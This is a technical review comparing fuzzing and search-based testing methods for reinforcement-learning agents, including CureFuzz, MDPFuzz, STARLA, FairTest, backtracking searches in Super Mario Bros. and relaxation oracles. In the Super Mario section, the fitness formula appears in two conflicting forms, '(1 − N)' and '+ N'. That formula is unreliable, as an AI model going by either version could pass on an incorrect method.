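*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, a fuzzer that measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights and maps each state to an arbitrary output. The other trains on states from earlier tests to predict that output. Its error is low for familiar kinds of state and high for new ones, so CureFuzz uses its average error over a run as a novelty score. CureFuzz favours seeds with high novelty, low reward, or a final state that changes a lot when the start changes a little.

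SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, uses a trained network to estimate, at set steps during a run, whether the states so far differ enough from those of other runs, and stops the run if they don't. This saves time, but it could miss a failure late in a run that began much like others.

He and colleagues also measured state coverage. They divided the range of each variable into bins and calculated the share of the resulting cells that the tests reached. With ten bins per variable, CureFuzz covered 3.4% of the cells for the first CARLA agent, 1.2% for ACAS Xu and less than 0.0001% for Cooperative Navigation. MDPFuzz covered less in all three. The figures are low partly because there are so many cells. A start in Cooperative Navigation consists of 12 numbers, which gives 10¹² cells, so a million starts could fill at most a millionth of them. Some cells may also contain only unreachable states,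 so even a perfect tester might not get close to 100%.

### Checking failures with a second policy

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared random testing with five fuzzers: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, quality-diversity search and G-Model. G-Model, by Li and colleagues, trains a generative model on normal tests and uses it to produce unusual ones. Kang and colleagues gave each method five 12-hour runs in each of three environments: CARLA, BipedalWalker and MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of Mazouni and Gotlieb's findings.

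In CARLA, the fuzzers could change the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles. A run counted as a crash if the car collided or didn't reach its destination within 200 steps. An agent that never moved would therefore fail, whereas it would have passed under MDPFuzz's original oracle. But some of these "crashes" may only be late arrivals.

Kang and colleagues wanted to exclude starts from which no agent could succeed. Each CARLA start contains dozens of numbers, so they couldn't check every start. Instead, they ran a second, independently trained policy on the same start and counted a failure as valid only if this validation policy succeeded, which shows that the start is solvable.

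If the validation policy also fails, the start may still be solvable. In the braking example, the tested policy crashes from 30 m at 20 m/s, although full braking would stop the car after 25 m. A validation policy that brakes at 6 m/s² would need 33 m, so it would crash too. The check would then discard the failure, even though the tested policy was at fault. Two policies trained in the same simulator may well share such a weakness.

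The check could discard the most failures in CARLA. The validation policies for MountainCar and BipedalWalker never failed on 1,000 random starts, but the one for CARLA failed on 25 (2.5%). The tested CARLA agent failed on 72 (7.2%). If the two sets of failures were unrelated, they would share about two starts. If all 25 were among the 72, the check would discard over a third of the tested agent's failures, whether or not a safe drive existed. Fuzzers search for difficult starts, so the check could discard an even larger share of the failures they find.

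Running more policies reduces the risk of discarding a solvable start. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a test if at least one policy in a set passes it, and score its difficulty by the share that fail. With five policies, a test scores 0.8 if four fail it but zero if all five do, so this method still discards a solvable start if every policy fails from it.

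In CARLA, the validation policy may also pass because it faced an easier situation than the tested agent, since random traffic can differ between two runs from the same start. Nor does a pass show that the start could occur in use. A start with the car halfway onto a pavement passes if the validation policy can drive away from there.

### Crash counts and kinds of crash

Kang and colleagues count a crash as unique if either its start or its trajectory differs from those of the other crashes, so almost identical crashes can each count as unique. To measure variety, they grouped similar crashes into clusters, using a method from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025). Input diversity is the number of clusters among the starts that led to crashes, and output diversity is the number among the trajectories.

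| Method | BipedalWalker: crashes | Input clusters | Output clusters | CARLA: crashes | Input clusters | Output clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
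| Quality diversity | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

These are averages over five sessions. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in both environments, but in CARLA its crashes formed only 2.0 output clusters, compared with 6.2 for random testing. The true gap may be wider. The clustering method chooses the number of clusters using a separation score that requires at least two, so a result of 2.0 could mean that all the crashes were of one kind.

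MDPFuzz's crash count in CARLA also varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 160 around the average of 291, compared with a standard deviation of about 7 for random testing. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz found 5,861 crashes and random testing found 5,731, and every method had 2.0 output clusters.

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's lead largely to its speed. This fits the comparison with SeqDivFuzz, which ran 7,413 tests in BipedalWalker while MDPFuzz ran 359,301. But random testing ran more tests than MDPFuzz in every environment and found fewer crashes. In CARLA, about 15% of MDPFuzz's tests led to a crash, compared with 7% of random tests. MDPFuzz's choice of seeds therefore seems to have helped it find crashes, but not different kinds of crash.

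Varied starts don't guarantee varied behaviour. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz had the highest input diversity, at 8.0 clusters, but only 2.0 output clusters. Quality-diversity search had 2.0 input clusters and 16.4 output clusters. SeqDivFuzz's input diversity varied widely between sessions, and differences in input diversity between methods weren't statistically significant in any of the three environments.

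The output clusters appear to correspond to different kinds of failure. Kang and colleagues examined a few BipedalWalker crashes and found that in one cluster the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, while in another it fell backwards after failing to recover its balance.

He and colleagues had ranked the fuzzers differently. In their BipedalWalker experiments, CureFuzz found 658 crashes and MDPFuzz found 126. The experiments used the original MDPFuzz code, which spent almost a second per test on its own calculations, compared with about 0.01 seconds for CureFuzz. The version that Kang and colleagues used ran about eight tests a second, so its calculations can't have taken as long.

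CureFuzz may also have been at a disadvantage in the newer study. It found 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker session, the same as the number of initial seeds, and stopped finding more within eight hours. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its strict rules for discarding seeds. Its novelty score may still be useful, because the number of crashes found in BipedalWalker fell from 658 to 367 when He and colleagues removed the score.

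### Overlap between fuzzers and the effect of repairs

The starts that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods in any of the three environments. This suggests that each method misses most of the failures. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from repeated catches. If two fuzzers each found 100 failing starts and had two in common, the estimated total would be 100 × 100 / 2 = 5,000. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Fuzzers that tend to find different kinds of start will overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. Different starts can also expose the same fault.

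The ends of the failed runs were more alike. For BipedalWalker, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a coming crash from the last 25 steps before it. A classifier trained on one method's crashes was at least 93% accurate when they tested it on another's. But a robot that is about to fall may move in much the same way whatever went wrong earlier, so the crashes may have had different causes.

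Retraining the agent gives a better indication of whether the fuzzers had found the same weaknesses. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on each method's crashes, mixed with ordinary experience, and then ran all six methods on each retrained agent. On the agent retrained with MDPFuzz's crashes, MDPFuzz found 19.5% fewer crashes than before and quality-diversity search found 59.3% fewer, but SeqDivFuzz found 105, up from 85. On the agent retrained with CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 47.8% more than before.

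SeqDivFuzz found fewer crashes than any other method, but only its crashes led to improvements against all six methods, ranging from 2.0% to 79.5%. However, the repair didn't make the agent more reliable on ordinary starts. The agent failed on 1.6% of 1,000 random starts both before and after the repair. About 14 of the 16 failures after the repair were regressions, which are failures on starts that the original agent had handled, so the repair had mostly replaced one set of failing starts with another.

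## STARLA: changing a state inside a recorded run

None of the fuzzers that Kang and colleagues compared changes a run after it has started. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present STARLA, which works with recorded runs. It can change the state at any recorded step and let the agent continue from there, or cut two runs and join the pieces. Some joined runs could never happen, so Zolfagharian and colleagues re-run the joined runs before reporting a failure.

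### Evolving whole episodes

STARLA is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters them, and selects the best for the next generation. Each candidate is a whole episode, stored as a list of state-action pairs. The first population is 1,500 ordinary runs of the agent from random starts, and the search lasts at most ten generations.

The search favours episodes with a low reward, episodes that a classifier predicts to be faulty, and episodes in which the agent was uncertain. It measures certainty by the gap in probability between the agent's chosen action and its second choice, averaged over the episode. Where the gap is small, a slight change to the state may change the action.

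The classifier and the joining step both rely on grouping similar states. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested agents trained by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates an action value Q(s, a) for each action. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as well as it can. Two states belong to the same group, called an abstract state, if

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a,

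where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d sets the width of the groups. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe STARLA as needing only the agent's training data, but a tester also needs these values from the network. He and colleagues left STARLA out of their comparison for this reason.

The classifier predicts a fault from the abstract states that appear in an episode. Mazouni and colleagues note that altered episodes may contain abstract states that are missing from the training data. When Zolfagharian and colleagues ran their Cart-Pole agent, they found 209 new abstract states on average, compared with 1,035 known ones. The classifier ignores new states, so it does little to guide the search in the unfamiliar situations that can follow a change inside a run.

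Zolfagharian and colleagues call an episode valid if each of its states is reachable from its initial state under the environment's transition function. They call it executable if the agent, starting from the same initial state, chooses the recorded action in every state.

Taken literally, these definitions don't guarantee coherence. In the braking example, an episode in which the car jumps from 40 m to 30 m would still be valid, because both states are reachable. It would also be executable if every recorded action were the one the policy chooses in that state.

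### Mutation: altering one state

To choose an episode to mutate, STARLA draws several from the population at random and favours the fitter ones. It then picks a step uniformly at random, alters the state there, and runs the agent from the altered state to generate the rest of the episode. The alteration is meant to represent imprecise sensors or actuators, or outside influences that the agent can't observe. For a car with a camera, Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest changing the brightness or contrast, adding small black rectangles to imitate dust on the lens, or changing the weather. For Cart-Pole, they slightly change the cart's position, its velocity and the angle of the pole.

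Changes in brightness and dust on the lens affect only the observation. STARLA changes a single step, whereas real dust would stay on the lens for many frames. Rain added to the image also affects only the observation, but rain in the simulator may make the road slippery for the rest of the drive.

The Cart-Pole changes are also ambiguous, because the agent observes the same four numbers that define the state. Zolfagharian and colleagues don't say whether they set the new values in the simulator or only show them to the agent, and they give no limit on the size of the changes. Changing only what the agent observes amounts to a sensor error, while changing the simulator's values too moves the cart itself. A knock could suddenly change the cart's velocity, but not its position.

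The size of the change matters because STARLA counts a fault when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. If a tester moves the cart from 2.35 to 2.45 units, the change causes the fault, whatever the agent does.

For a memoryless agent like this one, editing the physical state is equivalent to starting a new run from the edited state. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes a fuzzer that adds small random values to the same four numbers before the first step. STARLA can make equally small changes to states the agent has reached through its own actions, such as one with the cart near the edge and the pole leaning outwards.

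### Crossover: joining two runs

For crossover, STARLA picks an episode and a random step in it, then looks for another episode that contains the same abstract state. It swaps everything from those points onwards, producing two new episodes. The idea is that the agent values its options similarly in both states, so one run might plausibly continue as the other did.

Suppose the Cart-Pole agent reaches the two states below in different runs. The groups have a width of 1, as in Zolfagharian and colleagues' experiment.

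| | Run A, step 60 | Run B, step 90 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cart position, right of centre | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Cart velocity, to the right | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pole angle, to the right | 6° | 1° |
| Value of pushing left | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| Value of pushing right | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Values after rounding up | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |

In run A the pole leans further, and in run B the cart is closer to the edge, but the agent expects to keep the pole up for about 60 more steps in both. Crossover can therefore join the first 59 steps of run A to run B from step 90 onwards. At the join, the cart moves about 1.2 units in one step, a quarter of the 4.8-unit track. If run B ended with the cart crossing the right-hand edge, the joined episode also contains that fault.

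Run B had already shown that the agent fails from run B's state at step 90. The joined episode adds only the suggestion that run A could have led to that state, and that suggestion lacks coherence.

Zolfagharian and colleagues state that the agent chooses the same action in all states that share an abstract state. This would be true if the action values were equal, but values that are equal only after rounding don't guarantee it. In the example, the agent pushes right in run A and left in run B.

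About 250,000 recorded Cart-Pole states fell into 1,035 abstract states, an average of about 240 each. In Mountain Car, where the width was 500, about 270,000 recorded states fell into 93 abstract states, an average of about 2,900 each. Zolfagharian and colleagues examined the abstract states that best predicted faults and found that physical quantities such as position and velocity varied little within them. This makes large jumps less likely at those states, but they could still occur elsewhere.

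### Re-running joined episodes

To save time, STARLA doesn't run joined episodes during the search. Afterwards, Zolfagharian and colleagues put the simulator in the initial state of each promising episode and let the agent act. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, they replace its observation with the recorded state from that step. If it still doesn't choose the recorded action, they discard the episode. They keep only episodes that end in a failure.

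The replacement changes the agent's observation but not the cart's actual position. At step 60 of the joined episode, the cart is 0.4 units from the centre, and the agent would push right. The tester gives the agent an observation that puts the cart at 1.6 units, so the agent pushes left. The simulator applies that push to the cart at its actual position. The new run therefore follows the simulator's physics, but the agent acted on an observation that was wrong by 1.2 units.

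For the agents in this study, the rule for discarding episodes should have almost no effect. Their policies are deterministic and memoryless, and every recorded action was the agent's own choice in the recorded state, so the agent should always choose the same action when shown that state again. The rule can still remove an episode that doesn't end in a failure, but it doesn't test whether each recorded state could have followed from the one before.

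If nothing in the simulation is random after the start, as in the usual versions of Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, re-running an episode that began as run A without replacing any observations reproduces run A. In that case, joining two ordinary runs can produce a new failure only if the tester gives the agent at least one false observation.

Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacements as similar to noise from imperfect sensors. They say that replacements were infrequent, without giving a rate, and that the true and substituted states were close. The cosine distance was below 0.25 for 94% of the pairs in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. However, cosine distance compares the proportions between a state's numbers and ignores their overall size. The carts in the table's two states are 1.2 units apart, yet the states have a cosine distance of about 0.03, with angles in radians and the pole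 momentarily still in both.

The measure is even less informative in Mountain Car, where a state is a position and a velocity. The cosine distance between a car at −0.4 and one at −1.1, both with a velocity of 0.01, is about 0.0001. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) plots an example re-run in which the fault occurs when the car passes −1.2. The car at −1.1 is therefore almost at the unsafe edge, while the one at −0.4 is far from it.

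Zolfagharian and colleagues don't report what share of the joined episodes passed the check, but their averages allow an estimate. In Cart-Pole, the search produced 5,313 episodes to re-run and executed 128 mutated ones, which together yielded 2,367 faults. Between 42% and 45% of the re-run episodes therefore ended in a confirmed fault, depending on how many of the mutated ones failed. In Mountain Car, 2,809 episodes to re-run and 139 mutated ones yielded 466 faults, so the share was between 12% and 17%.

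The classifier had a precision of 97% in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car on runs it hadn't trained on. It was apparently less accurate on joined episodes than on complete, unaltered runs, although some episodes may have qualified for a re-run because of a low reward or low certainty rather than the classifier's prediction.

### Results in Cart-Pole and Mountain Car

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran STARLA 20 times on each task and compared it with random testing, giving both the same number of executed episodes. In one comparison, they treated the initial 1,500 runs as already available and left them out of both the budget and STARLA's fault count. In the other, they included those runs in both.

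| Task and budget | Episodes executed | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart-Pole, initial runs excluded | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32.3% |
| Cart-Pole, initial runs included | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +24.9% |
| Mountain Car, initial runs excluded | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19.5% |
| Mountain Car, initial runs included | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11.2% |

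All four differences were statistically significant, but they provide little evidence about altering a state inside a run, because mutated runs made up only 2.4% of the Cart-Pole budget without the initial runs and 4.7% of the Mountain Car budget. Even if all 128 mutated Cart-Pole runs had failed, they would not account for STARLA's lead of 578 failures. In Mountain Car, mutated runs could account for the whole lead of 76, but Zolfagharian and colleagues don't report their failures separately.

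The agents also failed often. The Cart-Pole agent kept the pole up for an average of 124 steps out of 200, and about a third of random tests ended in a fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer faults in real systems, where a search might help more because random tests would rarely find any.

The Cart-Pole oracle counts a fault only if the cart leaves the track, and treats dropping the pole as a normal ending. The agent earns one point per step until either event ends the run, so its reward doesn't distinguish between them. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a common failure in which the cart is near the right-hand edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent could have pushed left and dropped the pole, which the oracle would have accepted, although they say it had no choice but to push right and leave the track. The failure comes from a mismatch between the reward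 and the safety rule, which a tester could have found by comparing the two.

Zolfagharian and colleagues found this pattern with decision trees, which had a median precision of about 99% in Cart-Pole and 96% in Mountain Car. All the faulty episodes in the data came from STARLA, and all the safe ones came from ordinary runs. The trees may therefore have partly learned to recognise episodes that STARLA had altered.

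### Are adversarial attacks less realistic?

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that most earlier tests of sequential decision-making agents use adversarial attacks, which alter the agent's inputs to mislead it. They argue that these attacks create unrealistic states and test robustness to interference instead of whether the policy meets its safety requirements. For the claim that the states are unrealistic, they cite only a study of credit-scoring systems by Ghamizi and colleagues.

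An attack on the observation affects the run only through the agent's actions, so every later state can be reached through legal actions. The observation itself may be unrealistic, since dust or glare is unlikely to form a pattern calculated to mislead a particular network. The objection is therefore reasonable if the tester is looking for accidental faults, but the same pattern would be a realistic test if someone could tamper with the camera feed.

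STARLA avoids part of this problem because its suggested camera changes come from a list of plausible conditions and aren't calculated to mislead the network. But adding dust to an image still changes the observation, and the Cart-Pole changes have no stated limit. STARLA's certainty score also comes from research on adversarial attacks. Zolfagharian and colleagues use it to find episodes where it is easier to "lure the agent to take another action".

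The re-run check shows the agent a false state because that state leads to the action the tester wants. Nothing limits how far the false state can be from the true one, so the error can be large. Failures that depend on these replacements are robustness failures, although STARLA reports them as faults in the policy. A tester could count them separately by recording every replacement.

### FairTest and changes in later work

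*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) adapts this approach to teams of agents. It looks for episodes in which rewards are unevenly distributed, such as a chase in which one of three pursuers lags behind. Its mutation clearly changes the physical state. It restores the simulator to a recorded step, multiplies the positions and velocities of the tested agents by random factors, keeps the results within the environment's bounds, and runs the team from there. Staying within the bounds doesn't ensure that the agents could have reached their new positions.

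The timing of the edit also affects whether a failure can be attributed to what happens after it. FairTest calculates fairness as (Σxᵢ)² / (N Σxᵢ²), where x₁, …, x_N are the rewards of the N agents over the whole episode. A value of 1 means equal shares. If three agents have earned 9, 1 and 1 points, the value is 121 / 249, or about 0.49, well below the failure thresholds of 0.67 to 0.80. If the tester alters the state five steps before the end, the new run will probably count as a failure because of what happened before the edit. STARLA's mutation largely avoids this problem, because the cart or car must enter the unsafe region at or after the edit.

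FairTest keeps STARLA's crossover. Wang and Xie acknowledge that a joined sequence may not be a real trajectory, and, as in STARLA, they execute joined episodes only after the search.

They also tested STARLA itself on three team tasks with two training methods. In all six combinations, it found fewer unfair episodes than random testing, between 23% and 55% as many. STARLA was designed for single agents and unsafe states, so its guidance may not suit this problem.

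FairTest found the most failures in every combination, but the comparison doesn't seem to have used equal budgets. In a food-gathering task, it reported an average of 20,592 failures from a stated budget of 18,000 episodes. It also runs 7,500 candidate episodes in each of three rounds, and these 22,500 episodes alone exceed the budget.

In the chase task, Wang and Xie ran FairTest's mutation and crossover without guidance from the scores. This version found 908 failures for one team and 441 for the other, compared with 883 and 433 for random testing. If both methods had the same testing budget, changing and joining recorded runs added almost nothing without a good way to choose among the results.

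MASTest, another method in their comparison, perturbs the agents' actions at critical states instead of rewriting the states. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses crossover, but it joins lists of actions. When a tester replays such a list from the start, the simulator calculates every state from the one before, so the cart can't jump at the join.

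## Reaching later states through legal actions

A tester can also reach a later state by steering the run with actions the agent itself could take, then handing over control, instead of writing the state into the simulator. This keeps the run coherent and ensures that the state at the handover is reachable. An agent that uses several frames also gets a consistent input, as long as the tester passes it the last few frames from before the handover.

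In the braking example, the tester could let the car coast for half a second after the 40 m mark and switch the policy on at 30 m. Coasting for a full second is also legal, but it takes the car to 20 m, where no policy can prevent a crash. So the tester needs evidence that the agent could still avoid failure from the chosen state, as well as a legal route to it.

### A search that backs out of dead ends

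*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Tappler and colleagues, uses a depth-first search to find a reference trace, which is one complete solution of the task but not necessarily a good one. The search tries an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on. When it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back one step and tries the next action. If every action from a state has failed, it goes back another step. The search ends when it reaches the goal, and the reference trace consists of the moves that led there, leaving out the dead ends.

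Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it. A boundary state is a non-bad state from which at least one action can lead to a bad state. The search identifies boundary states as the states on the reference trace where it had to backtrack.

Suppose the search controls the braking car and chooses every half second between coasting and braking at 8 m/s², trying coasting first. Starting 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the car coasts to 30 m and then to 20 m. Every continuation from 20 m ends in a collision. The search works through 13 states, seven of them collisions, before it returns to 30 m and brakes instead. It then continues in the same way until the car stops 1 m from the obstacle.

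| State on the reference trace | Next action | If the car coasts instead | Boundary state | If the tested policy takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, 20 m/s | Coast | – | No | Stops 4.8 m short |
| 30 m, 20 m/s | Brake | Certain crash from 20 m | Yes | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 21 m, 16 m/s | Brake | Certain crash from 13 m | Yes | Hits at 6.8 m/s |
| 14 m, 12 m/s | Brake | Certain crash from 8 m | Yes | Hits at 2 m/s |
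| 9 m, 8 m/s | Coast | – | No | Stops 2.6 m short |
| 5 m, 8 m/s | Brake | Certain crash from 1 m | Yes | Hits at 3.7 m/s |
| 2 m, 4 m/s | Brake | Hits the obstacle | Yes | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 1 m, stationary | – | – | – | – |

The tested policy crashes from four of the five boundary states, and in each case the rest of the reference trace gives a way to avoid the crash.

The result depends on which action the search tries first. If it tries braking first, the car stops 15 m from the obstacle without reaching a dead end, and the search finds no boundary states. Mazouni and colleagues criticize the search more generally because it may not find any boundary states and can require a lot of computation if the task is hard. With two actions available at each step, the search may have to try 2²⁰ action sequences, or about a million, to rule out a mistake that only proves fatal 20 steps later.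 Tappler and colleagues suggest merging similar states to reduce the work, for example by ignoring how much time has passed.

### What backtracking proves

In a deterministic environment, the reference trace shows that every state on it is solvable. If the search got from 30 m to a safe stop, any crash from 30 m was avoidable. Mehta and colleagues also search for safe plans, but they do so after the agent has failed, whereas here the tester has the plan before the agent takes over.

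Backing out of a state is weaker evidence that the state was hopeless. If the environment is partly random, an action may have outcomes that the search never saw. The search therefore repeats each action

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times, where p is the probability of the rarest outcome and c is the desired confidence of seeing it. For p = 0.1 and c = 90%, this gives 22 repetitions. But the 90% applies to one action in one state. Over 50 such actions, the chance of seeing every outcome is only about 0.5%, and the tester has to know or guess p in the first place.

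The search also never revisits a state, so that it doesn't loop. If the only way out of a state leads back to an earlier one, the search abandons the later state as a dead end, even if the earlier state leads to the goal. This matters less in games where the player only moves forward.

Randomness also weakens the evidence from the reference trace. A state is bad only if failure is certain, so a state that the best possible policy would survive once in a hundred attempts is not bad. An agent that fails there 99 times out of 100 is performing as well as that policy, so its failures are not evidence of a fault. To judge the agent fairly, a tester would have to replay the reference moves from the same state many times and compare their failure rate with the agent's.

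### Safety tests in Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues applied the method to agents that play Nintendo's *Super Mario Bros.* Their simplest set of tests replays the reference actions up to each boundary state and then lets the agent play for 40 steps. A test fails if Mario dies during those steps. A second set gives the agent control a few steps before or after each boundary state. Those states are also on the reference trace, so Mario could have survived from them too.

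A third set goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every possible sequence of k actions before the handover. For the braking car's boundary state at 21 m and k = 1, it would return to 30 m and try both actions. Coasting would take the car to 20 m, where a crash is certain. Tappler and colleagues discard tests in which the replayed actions themselves end the game, but this test would remain. A failure in this set can therefore be unavoidable, whereas failures in the other two sets are always avoidable if the game is deterministic.

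The agents choose their moves with a deep Q-network that receives four consecutive screens, but they have different actions available. One can only run fast and jump to the right. Another, called basic, can also run slowly in both directions. The agent with the most actions, right-complex, cannot run left but can press up and down. The search used only the first agent's two moves, which the other agents also have, so each agent could have followed the escape route.

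Each set of tests found safety violations in every agent, even after 80,000 training episodes. In the simplest set, the right-complex agent failed about 38% of the time and the two-move agent about 10%. For the right-complex agent, the second set also found failures near two boundary states where the simplest set had found none, so moving the handover by a few steps can change whether the tests find a failure. On the game's second level, even the two-move agent failed almost every time at several boundary states.

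Tappler and colleagues think that having fewer actions made the two-move agent easier to train. The tests may also have favoured this agent because every route used only its two moves. It had probably seen states like those on the routes more often in training than the other agents had.

The search took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster. The short search time is encouraging, but an agent can finish most levels of this game by running and jumping to the right. The search would have far more to explore in a driving task with dozens of other vehicles.

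### Fuzzing the list of actions

All the boundary tests stay on or near one route through the level. To reach more varied states, Tappler and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that evolves lists of actions, whereas STARLA's evolves recorded episodes. They start from the reference trace and create 50 new lists in each of 50 generations. Most of these come from inserting, removing, changing or appending blocks of up to 15 actions. About a quarter come from joining the beginning of one list to the end of another.

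The fitness of a list is

F = 2C + 1.5P + (1 − N).

A list's fitness is 2C + 1.5P + N, where C is the number of states it visits that earlier generations had not, P is its positive reward, and N is the size of its negative reward, each divided by the highest value in the current generation. Suppose a list visits 30 new states when the best list visits 60, earns 80% of the highest positive reward, and incurs half of the largest penalty. Its fitness is 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.7, out of a possible 4.5. The paper's printed formula for C subtracts the two sets of states in the wrong order and would reward a list for missing states that others had visited, so reimplementations should follow the paper's description in words.

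The fittest list of actions from each generation becomes a fuzz trace. A test replays the first 20, 40, 60 or more actions of a randomly chosen fuzz trace, lets the agent finish the level, and compares the total reward with the fuzz trace's own total. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the best possible reward. When the replayed prefix was short, only the two-move agent trained for 80,000 episodes beat the fuzz traces. The basic agent hardly improved between 20,000 and 80,000 episodes of training.

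The reward from the shared prefix counts towards both totals, so the totals move closer together as the prefix gets longer. On the second level, the agents' totals came close to those of the fuzz traces only after long prefixes, which had already taken Mario past several dangerous places. A good score after a late handover is therefore weak evidence that the agent could have got that far alone.

### Comparing a state with an easier version of it

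Finding a complete solution to the task may take too much computation. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) shows how to identify avoidable failures without such a solution. Its tool, π-fuzz, uses the tested agent's success in a harder situation as evidence that the failure was avoidable.

The tool first builds a pool of test states through random walks. Each walk starts from a state already in the pool 80% of the time, and from a new initial state otherwise. It takes a random number of actions, up to 3 in a driving game and up to 25 in two other games. In some walks the actions are completely random, and in others the tool draws them from the probabilities that the agent's network assigns to each action. The final state joins the pool only if it differs enough from every state already there. Legal actions therefore lead from an initial state to every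 state in the pool.

The oracle relies on relaxation, an idea from automated planning. State t relaxes state s if any policy that avoids failure from s can be adapted to avoid failure from t. On a highway, removing a car ahead of the agent relaxes the state, because the same driving decisions that avoided a collision in heavier traffic would still work. Write P(π, s) for the probability that policy π fails from s, and P*(s) for the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. If π fails more often from the easier state t than from s, then

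P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t).

Some policy must therefore do better than π from t. If the agent crashes in 5% of runs on a crowded road and in 20% of runs on the same road with one fewer car, it could have avoided at least three-quarters of its crashes on the emptier road.

The basic version of the oracle takes a pool state where the agent failed and makes it slightly harder in up to 500 ways. If the agent succeeds from any of these harder states, its failure in the pool state was avoidable. The harder state might be unreachable, but this doesn't matter because the tool reports the failure in the pool state, which legal actions produced. An extended version instead takes a pool state that the agent handles, makes it easier, and reports any new failure. This finds many more failures, but each one occurs in a state that the tool has edited, so the random walk no longer guarantees that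 the state is reachable.

The argument is more convincing for some edits than for others. Removing a car clearly makes a highway easier to drive. Eniser and colleagues also treat smoother ground as easier for a walking robot, which is plausible but less certain to hold for every combination of speed and leg position.

### Failures the comparison finds and misses

Eniser and colleagues tested three trained agents, one each for Lunar Lander, BipedalWalker and Highway, in eight 24-hour sessions per agent. In Highway, a car has to get past faster traffic in the left lane and slower traffic in the right. Other cars enter and leave at random, so the tool usually fixes the random seed before comparing two runs. A failure counts as a "seed-bug" if another policy could have succeeded under the same seed. This criterion can penalise a sensible decision that turned out badly by chance, such as staying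 out of a lane where cars often appear but none did this time.

Highway is small enough to calculate the best possible policy, so the basic oracle's results can be checked directly. The oracle found an average of 71.2 of the 79.8 seed-bugs in the pool, missing about 11%. It found 59.1 in Lunar Lander and 13.3 in BipedalWalker, but nobody knows how many it missed there. A simple oracle that reported every failure would have found more in Lunar Lander, but a separate search showed that at least half of those failures were unavoidable.

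A slower oracle estimates the failure probabilities over all seeds from 50 runs per state. It reported 553.2 bugs in Highway, compared with 588.7 for the exact calculation. Some of the reported bugs may be due to chance. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 10% from both a state and its harder version, and it fails in exactly 5 of the 50 runs from the first. There is a 43% chance that it fails in fewer than 5 runs from the harder version. Over ten such comparisons, this will almost certainly happen at least once, and the oracle will report a bug that doesn't exist.

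The oracle detects an avoidable failure only when the agent succeeds in a harder version of the same situation, so it misses failures like the braking car's. To test whether the car's crash from 30 m at 20 m/s was avoidable, the oracle would make the situation harder, perhaps by moving the obstacle 2 m closer, and run the policy again. The policy always brakes too gently at that range, so it would crash in every harder version too, and the oracle would report nothing even though the original crash was avoidable. Running a second policy, as Kang and colleagues do, can catch this case if the second policy brakes harder.

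In Lunar Lander, π-fuzz found more seed-bugs when some random walks used the agent's own action probabilities (59.1) than when all walks were purely random (22.5). Random engine firing tends to put the craft in a hopeless position before the agent takes over. Removing the requirement that pool states differ from one another raised the count to 336.2, but the average distance between the bugs fell from 1.8 to 1.1, so probably many of the extra bugs were near-duplicates.

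*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper by Eniser, Lin and colleagues, describes a method that feeds such states back into training. The method tests the agent after every 2% of training and stores the states where it did worse than in a harder version of the same state. Up to half of the later training runs start from these states. Across six simulated tasks, the number of bugs fell clearly in Lunar Lander and Highway and slightly in two others, while the results in BipedalWalker and a road-intersection task were mixed. The method produced high-reward agents slightly less often than ordinary training did.

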